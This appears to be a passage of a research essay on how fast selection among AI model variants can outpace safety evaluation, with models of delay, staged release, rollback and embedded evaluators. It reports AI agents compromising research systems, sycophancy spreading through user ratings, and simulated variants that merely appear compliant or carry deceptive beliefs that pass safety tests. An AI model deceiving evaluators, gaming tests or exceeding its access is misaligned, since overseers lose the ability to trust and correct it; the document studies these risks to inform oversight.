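OpenAI has not published the size of its trial. In its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a trial with one user in a thousand would have included 500,000 people. A larger trial would not have helped, because users in the trial liked the update. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 52% of a flattering version's answers and 50% of a more honest version's. With 100 ratings of each, the flattering version scores higher only about 60% of the time. With 10,000 ratings of each, it scores higher 99.8% of the time. Pooling more ratings reduces the effect of chance, which makes selection for flattery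 more reliable.

Ratings can also come too early. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Even a million first impressions may not show what users will think after a month. But measuring for longer does not solve the problem if the measure rewards flattery, and HH also did well on how often people came back.

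Going back to an earlier variant did not fully remove the sycophancy either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, called GG internally, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sycophancy survived because it came with abilities the company valued, much as wrong answers spread with short ones in Pilgrim and colleagues' market.

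OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. Under this policy, testers' doubts count separately from the trial results, which they did not when OpenAI chose HH.

### Choices based on very few encounters

Individual users decide on much less evidence than companies do. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in early 2026 and found that only 27% would be willing to try a customer service chatbot again after a bad experience. Such answers are an imperfect guide to behaviour. In the same survey, 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service.

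Suppose customers do behave as they say, and one company's chatbot fails in 10% of conversations while another's fails in 20%. After each conversation, the better chatbot loses 7.3% of its remaining users and the worse one 14.6%. After ten conversations, the better one has kept 47% of its users and the worse one 21%. The more reliable chatbot gains even though each departure follows a single failure and many customers leave it because of bad luck. The better chatbot loses one customer for about every 14 conversations, so if each departure counts as a selection event, its s is only about 14.

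Heavy AI users can switch especially easily because they already use several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people in late 2025, mostly through online technology communities. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82% had used at least two in the past six months and 53% at least three. Many of their reasons for choosing an assistant had little to do with how it performed in any one encounter. ChatGPT attracted users with its interface, DeepSeek through word of mouth and Grok with its content policy. Such reasons act like the baseline fitness in Roca and colleagues' model, which weakens the effect of fast selection.

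Habit also mattered. People whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who came to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues recruited mainly enthusiasts, so the general public may switch less.

Some products ask users to compare two agents directly. In Arena Mode, a feature of a code editor made by the company Cognition, two agents answer the same request, the user picks one answer, and both agents continue from it. Devin's *Arena Leaderboard* (2026) gives the final results on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 1,098 points and Claude Opus 4.5 second with 1,081, so Opus 4.6 would be expected to win 52% of votes between them. The lowest-rated model, with 911 points, would still be expected to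 win about a quarter of its votes against the leader. A single vote is therefore weak evidence about which agent is better.

Pooled votes are much more informative, but they measure whatever users care about. Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard* reports early results from 40,000 votes in a week. Users could vote as soon as one agent had finished, and they often preferred a quick answer that was good enough. GPT 5.2 did better on a low thinking setting than on a medium one. An agent that saves time by skipping a safety check could gain votes in the same way, and more votes would not reveal the omission.

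Cognition has also used impatience as a training signal. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, trained an agent to find bugs, measured how long staff waited before switching away from it, and used the results to penalise slow answers. When they applied the penalty from the start, the agent tended to become fast but shallow and missed real bugs, so they trained it first to find bugs and then to save time.

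Companies can also exploit the noise in pooled votes on leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. In its simulation, a company that tested 20 variants privately and published only the best raised its top score by about 50 points. Against an equally good rival, that higher score suggests the company would win 57% of votes instead of 50%. The best score among many variants is partly luck, so this practice makes selection less accurate, but it does not particularly favour defectors.

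Automatic routing chooses a model for every question, but selection occurs when the routing rule changes, because assigning one question to a model does not copy the model or drop its rival. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, a router sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. The *GPT-5 System Card* lists the pooled signals used to train the router: users' switches between models, their preferences between answers and measured correctness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI removed the router for users on its free and $5 plans and gave them GPT-5.2 Instant by default. That single decision changed the model that hundreds of millions of people used.

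In agent marketplaces, AI systems choose between sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studied a simulated market in which AI agents shopped for their users. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the task. Sellers in such a market gain more by responding quickly than by making a better offer. Each choice here rests on one offer, and a seller's agent deals only with buyers, so it competes with agents it has never dealt with.

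Agents that bid against each other affect each other's results. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) analyses markets in which agents bid to answer each prompt and earn more for better answers. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so agents bid less than the prompt is worth to them. Suppose one agent values a prompt at 10 and bids 5, while another values it at 8 and bids 6. The second agent wins and makes a profit of 2, although the first would have produced more value. In the paper's simulations, the value lost this way was often much smaller than the theoretical worst case. If the platform replaced each loser with a copy of the winner, it would not learn from the example auction what the first agent could have earned with a higher bid.

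In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents bargained with each other in four parallel markets, two run entirely on the model Opus and two on a mix of Opus and the smaller Haiku. The 69 agents made 186 deals, so each took part in more than five on average. If participants had then compared their agent's average result with that of one former partner, the comparison would have drawn on more than four encounters per agent, the number at which cooperators start to gain in the Harmony example. But nobody switched models during the experiment.

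### Where fast selection could favour defectors

The table lists these cases, and its last three rows are hypothetical. The figures for s are rough, and the two marked "assumed" depend on the assumptions stated earlier.

| How variants are chosen | Estimated s | Do the agents being compared deal with each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor releases a new Tab model | 25–33 million | no |
| OpenAI tries out a GPT-4o update | 500,000 or more (assumed) | no |
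| Cognition ranks agents by a week of votes | 40,000 | no |
| Cursor releases a new Composer | at least 10,000 | no |
| Customers leave a chatbot after a failure | about 14 (assumed) | no |
| A user picks one of two answers | 1 | no |
| A buying agent accepts the first proposal | 1 | no |
| A platform copies the winner of each auction (hypothetical rule) | 1 | yes, by outbidding each other |
| Project Deal participants copy a former partner's model after a week (hypothetical) | 186 | yes |
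| A trader loses one bargain and adopts the other side's agent (hypothetical) | 1 | yes |

No documented choice both has a small s and compares agents that have interacted with each other. When s is small, as when customers leave after one failure, the rival is usually a product that took no part in the interaction. One chatbot cannot improve its standing by making another chatbot's conversation go worse, so its relative payoff adds nothing to the comparison.

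It is hard for users to copy a partner's agent after a single encounter, because they have to know that the other side did better, find out which variant it used and be able to get it. In Project Deal, participants with weaker agents did not even know that the other side had done better. The operator of a marketplace has none of these problems, because it sees both sides' results and controls the agents. The same is true of a developer who trains bargaining agents by pairing them and copying the winner of each bargain. Fast selection is therefore most likely to favour defectors inside automated systems, where it doesn't depend on users noticing which agent did better.

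An operator can avoid the problem by pooling results. Suppose half the agents in the marketplace are honest and half are misleading, and the operator compares the average profit of the two versions. After one bargain between an honest and a misleading agent, the misleading version looks better. After ten bargains between randomly paired agents, the honest version has the higher average about 80% of the time, and after 100, about 99.9% of the time. Because results from different agents count towards the same average, the operator doesn't need a long record for any single agent.

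The operator should wait for a fixed number of bargains before each choice, rather than a fixed period. A marketplace with 336,000 bargains a week averages 2,000 an hour, while a niche market with 20 a day averages fewer than one, so choosing hourly would mean extremely fast selection in the niche market.

The operator can protect against this even when data are scarce by comparing agents that have bargained with independent partners rather than with each other. Hauert and Miękisz showed that the number of encounters then has no effect on whether honest or misleading agents gain on average. This remedy fails in very small markets, such as a private exchange with three or four agents, because rivals soon become partners.

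Neither remedy works if the harmful variant earns more from the average partner, so developers also need a separate measure of harm.

### An experiment that would test the theory

An experiment could separate the effect of speed from the effect of comparing partners. It would need about 400 AI agents, half instructed to bargain honestly and half to mislead. A computer would classify what each agent did and assign it a payoff from the Harmony example. Each agent would bargain once with a stranger and remember nothing afterwards, because repeated matches shrink the defector's lead.

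In each cycle, the researchers would pair agents at random for 2s encounters, where s is 1, 3, 10 or 100, with no agent playing twice. They would then use one of three methods to choose an agent to copy.

- **Linked comparison.** They pick s of the encounters at random, and everyone who took part in those competes to be copied. Each agent's chance is proportional to its payoff, as in Roca and colleagues' model.
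- **Independent comparison.** They pick one agent at random from each of the 2s encounters, and these agents compete under the same rule. None of them has played another.
- **No selection.** They copy an agent at random, whatever its payoff.

Under both linked and independent comparison, 2s agents compete in each cycle, each with a record of one encounter. The two differ only in whether an agent's partner is also its rival. The researchers would first keep the population at half cooperators and half defectors and record which type they would have copied. The next table gives the predicted share of copies that are cooperators, calculated from the payoffs for a large population.

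| s | Linked comparison | Independent comparison | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 54% | 61% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | 62% | 62% | 50% |

Defectors should gain only under linked comparison at s = 1. With 1,000 cycles per condition, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 38% or 60% from 50%. The researchers could apply all three rules to the same encounters, so they would need 2,000 bargains at s = 1 and 200,000 at s = 100.

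They could then let the population change by giving each copy to a random agent. Under linked comparison at s = 1, cooperators should fall from 50% to 5% after about 2,400 selection events. In the other seven conditions with selection, cooperators should take over. Without selection, either type is equally likely to take over. If a language model rewrote the instructions each time they were copied, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, the condition without selection would also show whether rewriting by itself makes agents more or less honest.

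A second version with c raised from 0.75 to 0.99 would test whether the payoffs determine how fast selection has to be to favour defectors. Under linked comparison, a rare defector should then be copied 60% more often than it is replaced at s = 1, 13% more often at s = 3, and only 3% more often at s = 10. At s = 100 it should be copied less often than it is replaced, but by less than 1%. Detecting the differences at s = 10 and s = 100 would therefore take far more data. Under independent comparison, rare defectors should decline slightly at every value of s.

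If moves and payoffs were fixed, a simulation would give the same answers at almost no cost. AI agents are worth testing because they may not follow instructions and because real bargains may have different payoffs. In a further version, the researchers should therefore measure a, b, c and d in a trial without selection, then pay agents their actual profits. In the bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, several models made misleading claims and still got the smaller share, so c might be below b. If it is, cooperators should gain at every s under both kinds of comparison. If defectors gained under independent comparison even though the measured payoffs formed a Harmony game, the theory would be missing something about how AI agents behave. If cooperators gained under linked comparison at s = 1 even though c was well above b, the concern about fast selection would lose its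 main theoretical support for agents of this kind.

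## Whether safety evaluation can keep up

Such an experiment could show whether unsafe agents become more common when selection is fast. If they do, for that reason or any other, the harm they cause also depends on how soon a safety evaluation finds them and how many copies people then remove.

### A simple model of delay

The selective advantage of unsafe variants, σ, is unknown for real deployments, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose unsafe variants make up 1% of the copies in use. Their odds against safe ones are then 1 to 99, and these odds multiply by e^σ in each selection round. If σ is 0.1, the odds grow by about 10.5% per round, and unsafe copies reach half the population after ln(99)/0.1, or about 46, rounds. That takes less than ten days if a round lasts five hours, as Composer's release cycle does. After another 46 rounds, 99% of copies are unsafe.

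Now suppose that a safety evaluation takes place every G rounds and removes a share q of the unsafe copies but none of the safe ones. In each cycle, the odds first multiply by e^(σG) and then by 1 − q. Unsafe copies therefore decline in the long run only if

G < −ln(1 − q)/σ.

The table gives this limit for a σ of 0.1.

| Share of unsafe copies removed (q) | Limit on G, in rounds | Limit at five hours a round |
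|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 5 hours |
| 50% | 6.9 | 35 hours |
| 90% | 23 | 4.8 days |
| 99% | 46 | 9.6 days |

An evaluation that catches half of the unsafe copies works as well as one that catches nine in ten if it runs about 3.3 times as often. If σ is 0.01 instead of 0.1, all the limits are ten times as long.

In the earlier example of weekly switching, the misleading version's odds grew 3.3-fold in six weeks. If an evaluation every six weeks removed 90% of misleading agents, those odds would fall to a third of their previous level in each cycle. If it removed only half, the odds would still grow by two thirds per cycle.

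None of this applies if σ is negative. In the Harmony example with 100 agents, defectors have a σ of 0.005 per selection event when s is 1, so an evaluation that removes 90% of them must happen at least every 460 events to keep up. When s is 10, defectors decline however rarely anyone tests. Delay can still be harmful, because a declining variant does damage while it lasts. At a σ of −0.1, a variant takes 46 rounds to fall from half the population to 1%.

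The model also assumes that results are available immediately. Suppose a company starts an evaluation every ten rounds and each takes 50 rounds. Results still arrive every ten rounds, so the limit on G is the same. But the first result comes after 50 rounds, when a type that started at 1% with a σ of 0.1 has reached 60%. That result describes variants from 50 rounds earlier, so it is useful only if the current ones closely resemble them.

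### How long evaluations take

Reports by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, indicate how long the delays are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It came out in May, after an assessment that ended on March 16. On May 8, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. The longest delay was nearly four months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

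That verdict came 16 weeks, or about 540 five-hour rounds, after the date it refers to. The model allows only 23 rounds when evaluations remove 90% of unsafe copies and σ is 0.1.

Public authorities have also needed months to respond. The intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models happened in July 2026. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. On December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which would then need more time to reach any findings.

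Comparing these delays with a five-hour cycle is unfair to companies whose main models change much less often. If a company chooses a new model every eight weeks, 16 weeks contain only two selection events. But a single event can move most users at once, as when OpenAI changes ChatGPT's default model. A variant that goes from 1% to 99% of use in one round has a σ of 9.2, and reversing that change after a later evaluation would require removing 99.99% of its copies. OpenAI could do this with the GPT-4o update because it controlled all the copies, but by then people had used the model for several days.

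Tests before release therefore matter most for such models. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single capped connection to the model, so they could not run large evaluations before the release date. Companies gave access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore had to stay on good terms with them.

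Less time can also mean a lower q. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on other evidence, including some from Anthropic. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measurement depended heavily on how METR chose to treat the results. Both tests were of ability, and they show that a test can finish on time without producing a clear answer.

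### Evaluators inside the companies

Letting evaluators work inside a company before it has a finished model can shorten the delay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is training a model or using it internally. Its main example is the intrusion at Hugging Face. Many selection events can take place during development before an outside evaluator sees anything.

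By mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. But Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

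METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive confidential data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Such access may help evaluators find more problems but leave other people less able to check their reasoning.

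OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

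OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the promise.

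The terms Transluce lists do not include the power to block or withdraw a model. Its full findings go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. In the delay model, q is zero until someone acts on a finding, so the effect of resident evaluators depends on how quickly the company acts on what they find.

Companies can respond quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on July 20 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. A pause like this stops selection and gives evaluators time to catch up. At five hours a round, two weeks would otherwise have contained 67 rounds of selection.

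Restrictions on one model can also shift activity to others. In August OpenAI imposed new limits because its Astra model might have advanced hacking abilities. Computing power assigned to models of that class fell by about 59% the following week, but other models received about 17% more, which offset most of the reduction.

### How fast a population of variants can change

The delay model covers only selection among existing variants. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* compares such selection with faster ways of changing. In its model, each member of a population takes one of two actions, and only members whose action succeeds in that generation leave copies. A lineage does best if the share of its members taking each action matches the probability that the action will succeed. A lineage whose members always take the same action dies out the first time that action fails.

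In the paper's numerical example, one action's probability of success rises from 40% to 60%. Only one member of the population in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. The table shows how many generations the population needs, on average, to eliminate 99% of the growth loss caused by the change. The last column gives the equivalent time at five hours per generation.

| How behaviour changes | Generations | Time |
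|---|---|---|
| selection only | 145 | 30 days |
| selection and inherited learning | 22 | 4.6 days |
| the same, plus a search with one new variant per generation | 6.2 | 31 hours |
| the same, with ten new variants per generation | 3.9 | 20 hours |

Evaluations timed only to the speed of selection could miss the whole change. However, the exact figures depend on the assumptions that learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and that a new variant closes up to half of it. The paper did not estimate these values from real AI systems.

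Faster adaptation can also bring a population to the wrong goal sooner. Suppose the measure guiding learning and search targets 50%, although 60% would be best. (This case is a new calculation from the paper's equations.) The agents would settle at 50% and keep about a quarter of their original growth loss, and trying more variants would only get them there sooner. The rare members that already behaved correctly would eventually take over, but would take roughly 450 generations to reach half the population. Selection corrects the error in this model because it rewards the right behaviour, but it would make the error worse if unsafe variants earned more.

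Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine how long selection takes without such help. In their model, AI systems that spend resources on helping people make fewer copies of themselves in normal times, but people may favour these systems when restoring AI after a failure. If the best-adapted type starts with z times as many copies as a rival, where z is less than 1, the expected time until it draws level is at least

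ln(1/z) / (difference in growth rates).

This has the same form as the delay model. With z at 1/99 and a difference of 0.1, the result is again 46 generations.

In three simulated cases where people stop controlling which systems can copy themselves, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to its long-run composition, or about four to fifteen months at five hours a generation. The change was slow because the types grew at similar rates and random failures temporarily favoured one or another.

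Slow change gives evaluators more time but can also mislead them. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, helpful behaviour averaged at least 87% over the first 50 generations, although in one case it would eventually fall to 20%. An evaluation during that period would have found a mostly helpful population.

Two evaluations would be more informative than one, because the change in log odds between them, divided by the number of rounds, is an estimate of σ. If the unsafe share doubles from 1% to 2% in seven rounds, σ is about 0.1. Testing a random sample of about 2,300 copies in each evaluation would detect such a rise about 80% of the time, which would let evaluators act while unsafe copies were still rare.

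### Checks at every update

Developers can avoid much of the delay by testing every new variant automatically before anyone uses it. G is then 1, however short a round is, and unsafe variants decline if q is greater than 1 − e^(−σ). When σ is 0.1, the tests need to catch just over 9.5% of them. Even if the odds of an unsafe variant doubled every round, catching slightly more than half would be enough.

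Lo and Zhao give an example that shows how much the frequency of safety checks matters. If helping people reduces a variant's copies by 5% each generation and brings no reward, the variant shrinks about 13-fold relative to a fully self-interested one over 50 generations. A check every 50 generations would have to remove 92% of the self-interested copies to offset this, while a check every generation would have to remove only 5%.

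Some companies already test updates this way. Cursor, for example, runs coding tests for Composer, although these mainly measure quality. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method aimed more directly at undesirable behaviour. OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model, after protecting users' privacy, to estimate how the model would behave once released. OpenAI found one form of cheating this way before release, and models were less likely to recognise that they were being tested.

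If the relevant tests can be automated, evaluation can become as fast as selection. This is the strongest argument against the view that safety testing must fall behind, but it assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. If so, 22 checks that each catch 10% of unsafe variants together catch 90%. If the checks are identical, a variant that passes the first will probably pass the rest, and all 22 may catch little more than the first. If the checks cannot detect a kind of fault (q = 0), variants with that fault spread as if nobody were testing.

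False alarms weaken frequent checks too. If a check removes 10% of unsafe variants but also 5% of safe ones, the odds fall by only about 5%, which is not enough to offset a σ of 0.1. With the same false-alarm rate, the check would have to remove at least 14% of unsafe variants.

Checking an agent only when its developer updates it also leaves later selection unchecked. Traders in the marketplace can keep switching to a version for months after its last update. An agent that behaved well in tests with honest partners may behave differently once most of its partners are misleading, and without an update, nothing would trigger a new check.

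### Tests also select

An evaluation that removes some variants and spares others is a form of selection. The filter in the earlier example caught 99% of ordinary faulty agents but only half of a rare type. With a σ of 0.1 for both types, the first evaluation would hold faulty agents in check if it came within about 46 rounds. After two evaluations, the rare type would be in the majority and the limit would be about 10 rounds, eventually falling to 7. A schedule that was adequate at first could therefore fail later, even if the test and the speed of selection stayed the same.

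Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied this effect in simulated models, each made up of a set of beliefs. Each belief has a signal, which affects the model's score on a safety test, and a true value, which is its real effect on the world. Deceptive beliefs have a good signal but a negative true value. Models with higher test scores leave more copies.

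When signals and true values were unrelated, selection raised the share of deceptive beliefs from 25% to 35%. The average true value hardly changed, so the models were no more harmful overall, but the harm was harder to detect. This was because selection tended to eliminate beliefs with bad signals, whether or not those beliefs were harmful.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. The deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs, and the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the increase, because the 32% includes any belief with a good signal and a negative true value, whichever group it came from. The neutral group's average true value was only slightly above zero, so it must have contained many such beliefs from the start.

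Improving the match between test signals and true values lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and lowered the average true value. Combining both measures with random changes to the models' beliefs reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and increased true value, without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. Eicher treats lower scores as an economic cost, but a lower score on a more accurate test isn't necessarily a loss.

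The penalty for failing a test can also affect which variants win. Lo and Zhao compare self-interested variants, compliant variants, and display variants, which only look compliant. Being compliant reduces a variant's copies by 10%, and only looking compliant reduces them by 15%. The evaluation wrongly passes 10% of self-interested variants, wrongly fails 10% of compliant ones, and passes all display variants. The penalty for failing is the loss of a further share of copies. The table gives the number of copies each type leaves, relative to a variant that loses none.

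| Penalty | Self-interested | Compliant | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 |

Compliant variants do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't deter self-interested variants, while a stronger one does too much damage to compliant variants that fail by mistake. Lo and Zhao conclude that harsher control does not always make AI safer.

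The upper limit on the penalty comes entirely from false alarms. By their formula, it disappears once the error rate falls below about 5.6%, and even the most severe penalty then favours compliance. This result holds only because appearing compliant is harder than complying. If appearing compliant were easier, display variants would beat compliant ones at any penalty. Evaluators therefore need tests that are accurate and hard to pass without real improvement, which can be difficult to achieve with an automatic check that takes only minutes.

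### Scheduling checks and limiting harm

Developers can schedule the more thorough tests by date or by number of updates. With a weekly test, G is about 34 if updates come every five hours. At one update an hour, G rises to 168 without anyone having decided to test less. A test after every 20 updates keeps G at 20 in both cases, but updating five times as fast then requires five times as many tests. A company that can't afford the extra tests would have to slow its updates or openly relax its rule.

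A rule that bases retesting on updates also has gaps. A minor correction counts as much as a major change, and traders can switch between versions without any update. A better trigger would also include how many traders have switched since the last test. A final deadline can ensure that a system that rarely changes still gets tested.

*Staged release* limits the harm while a test is under way. A developer first gives a new variant to a small group of users and expands that group only if the results are satisfactory. Suppose an unsafe variant starts with 1% of users and σ is 0.1. Without staged release, it would reach half of users in 46 rounds, and over those rounds it would handle about fifteen times as much use as it would if the developer kept it at 1%. The limit works for any σ, because the variant cannot spread until the developer allows it.

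The small group also makes rare faults harder to find. A variant that fails dangerously once in 10,000 bargains would fail about 34 times a week if it handled all of the marketplace's trade, but only about once every three weeks if it handled 1%. And a trial helps only if someone measures the harm, as OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update showed.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier variant. A company that runs its models on its own servers can replace every copy almost at once, which is equivalent to a q close to 1, but it cannot replace copies that users have downloaded. Instructions and other text are easier to correct than a model's weights, because nobody can precisely undo a change to the weights (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*). A developer can restore an old checkpoint, but then loses everything the model has learned since.

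The later evaluators find a fault, therefore, the more updates a rollback discards. At one update every five hours, a rollback discards about 34 updates if they find the fault after a week, and about 540 if they find it after 16 weeks. Some sycophancy remained after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because OpenAI was reluctant to discard updates in this way.

A rollback doesn't change what the selection process rewards. If one copy in a thousand is unsafe after the rollback and σ is still 0.1, unsafe copies will make up half the population again after 69 rounds, or about two weeks at five hours a round.
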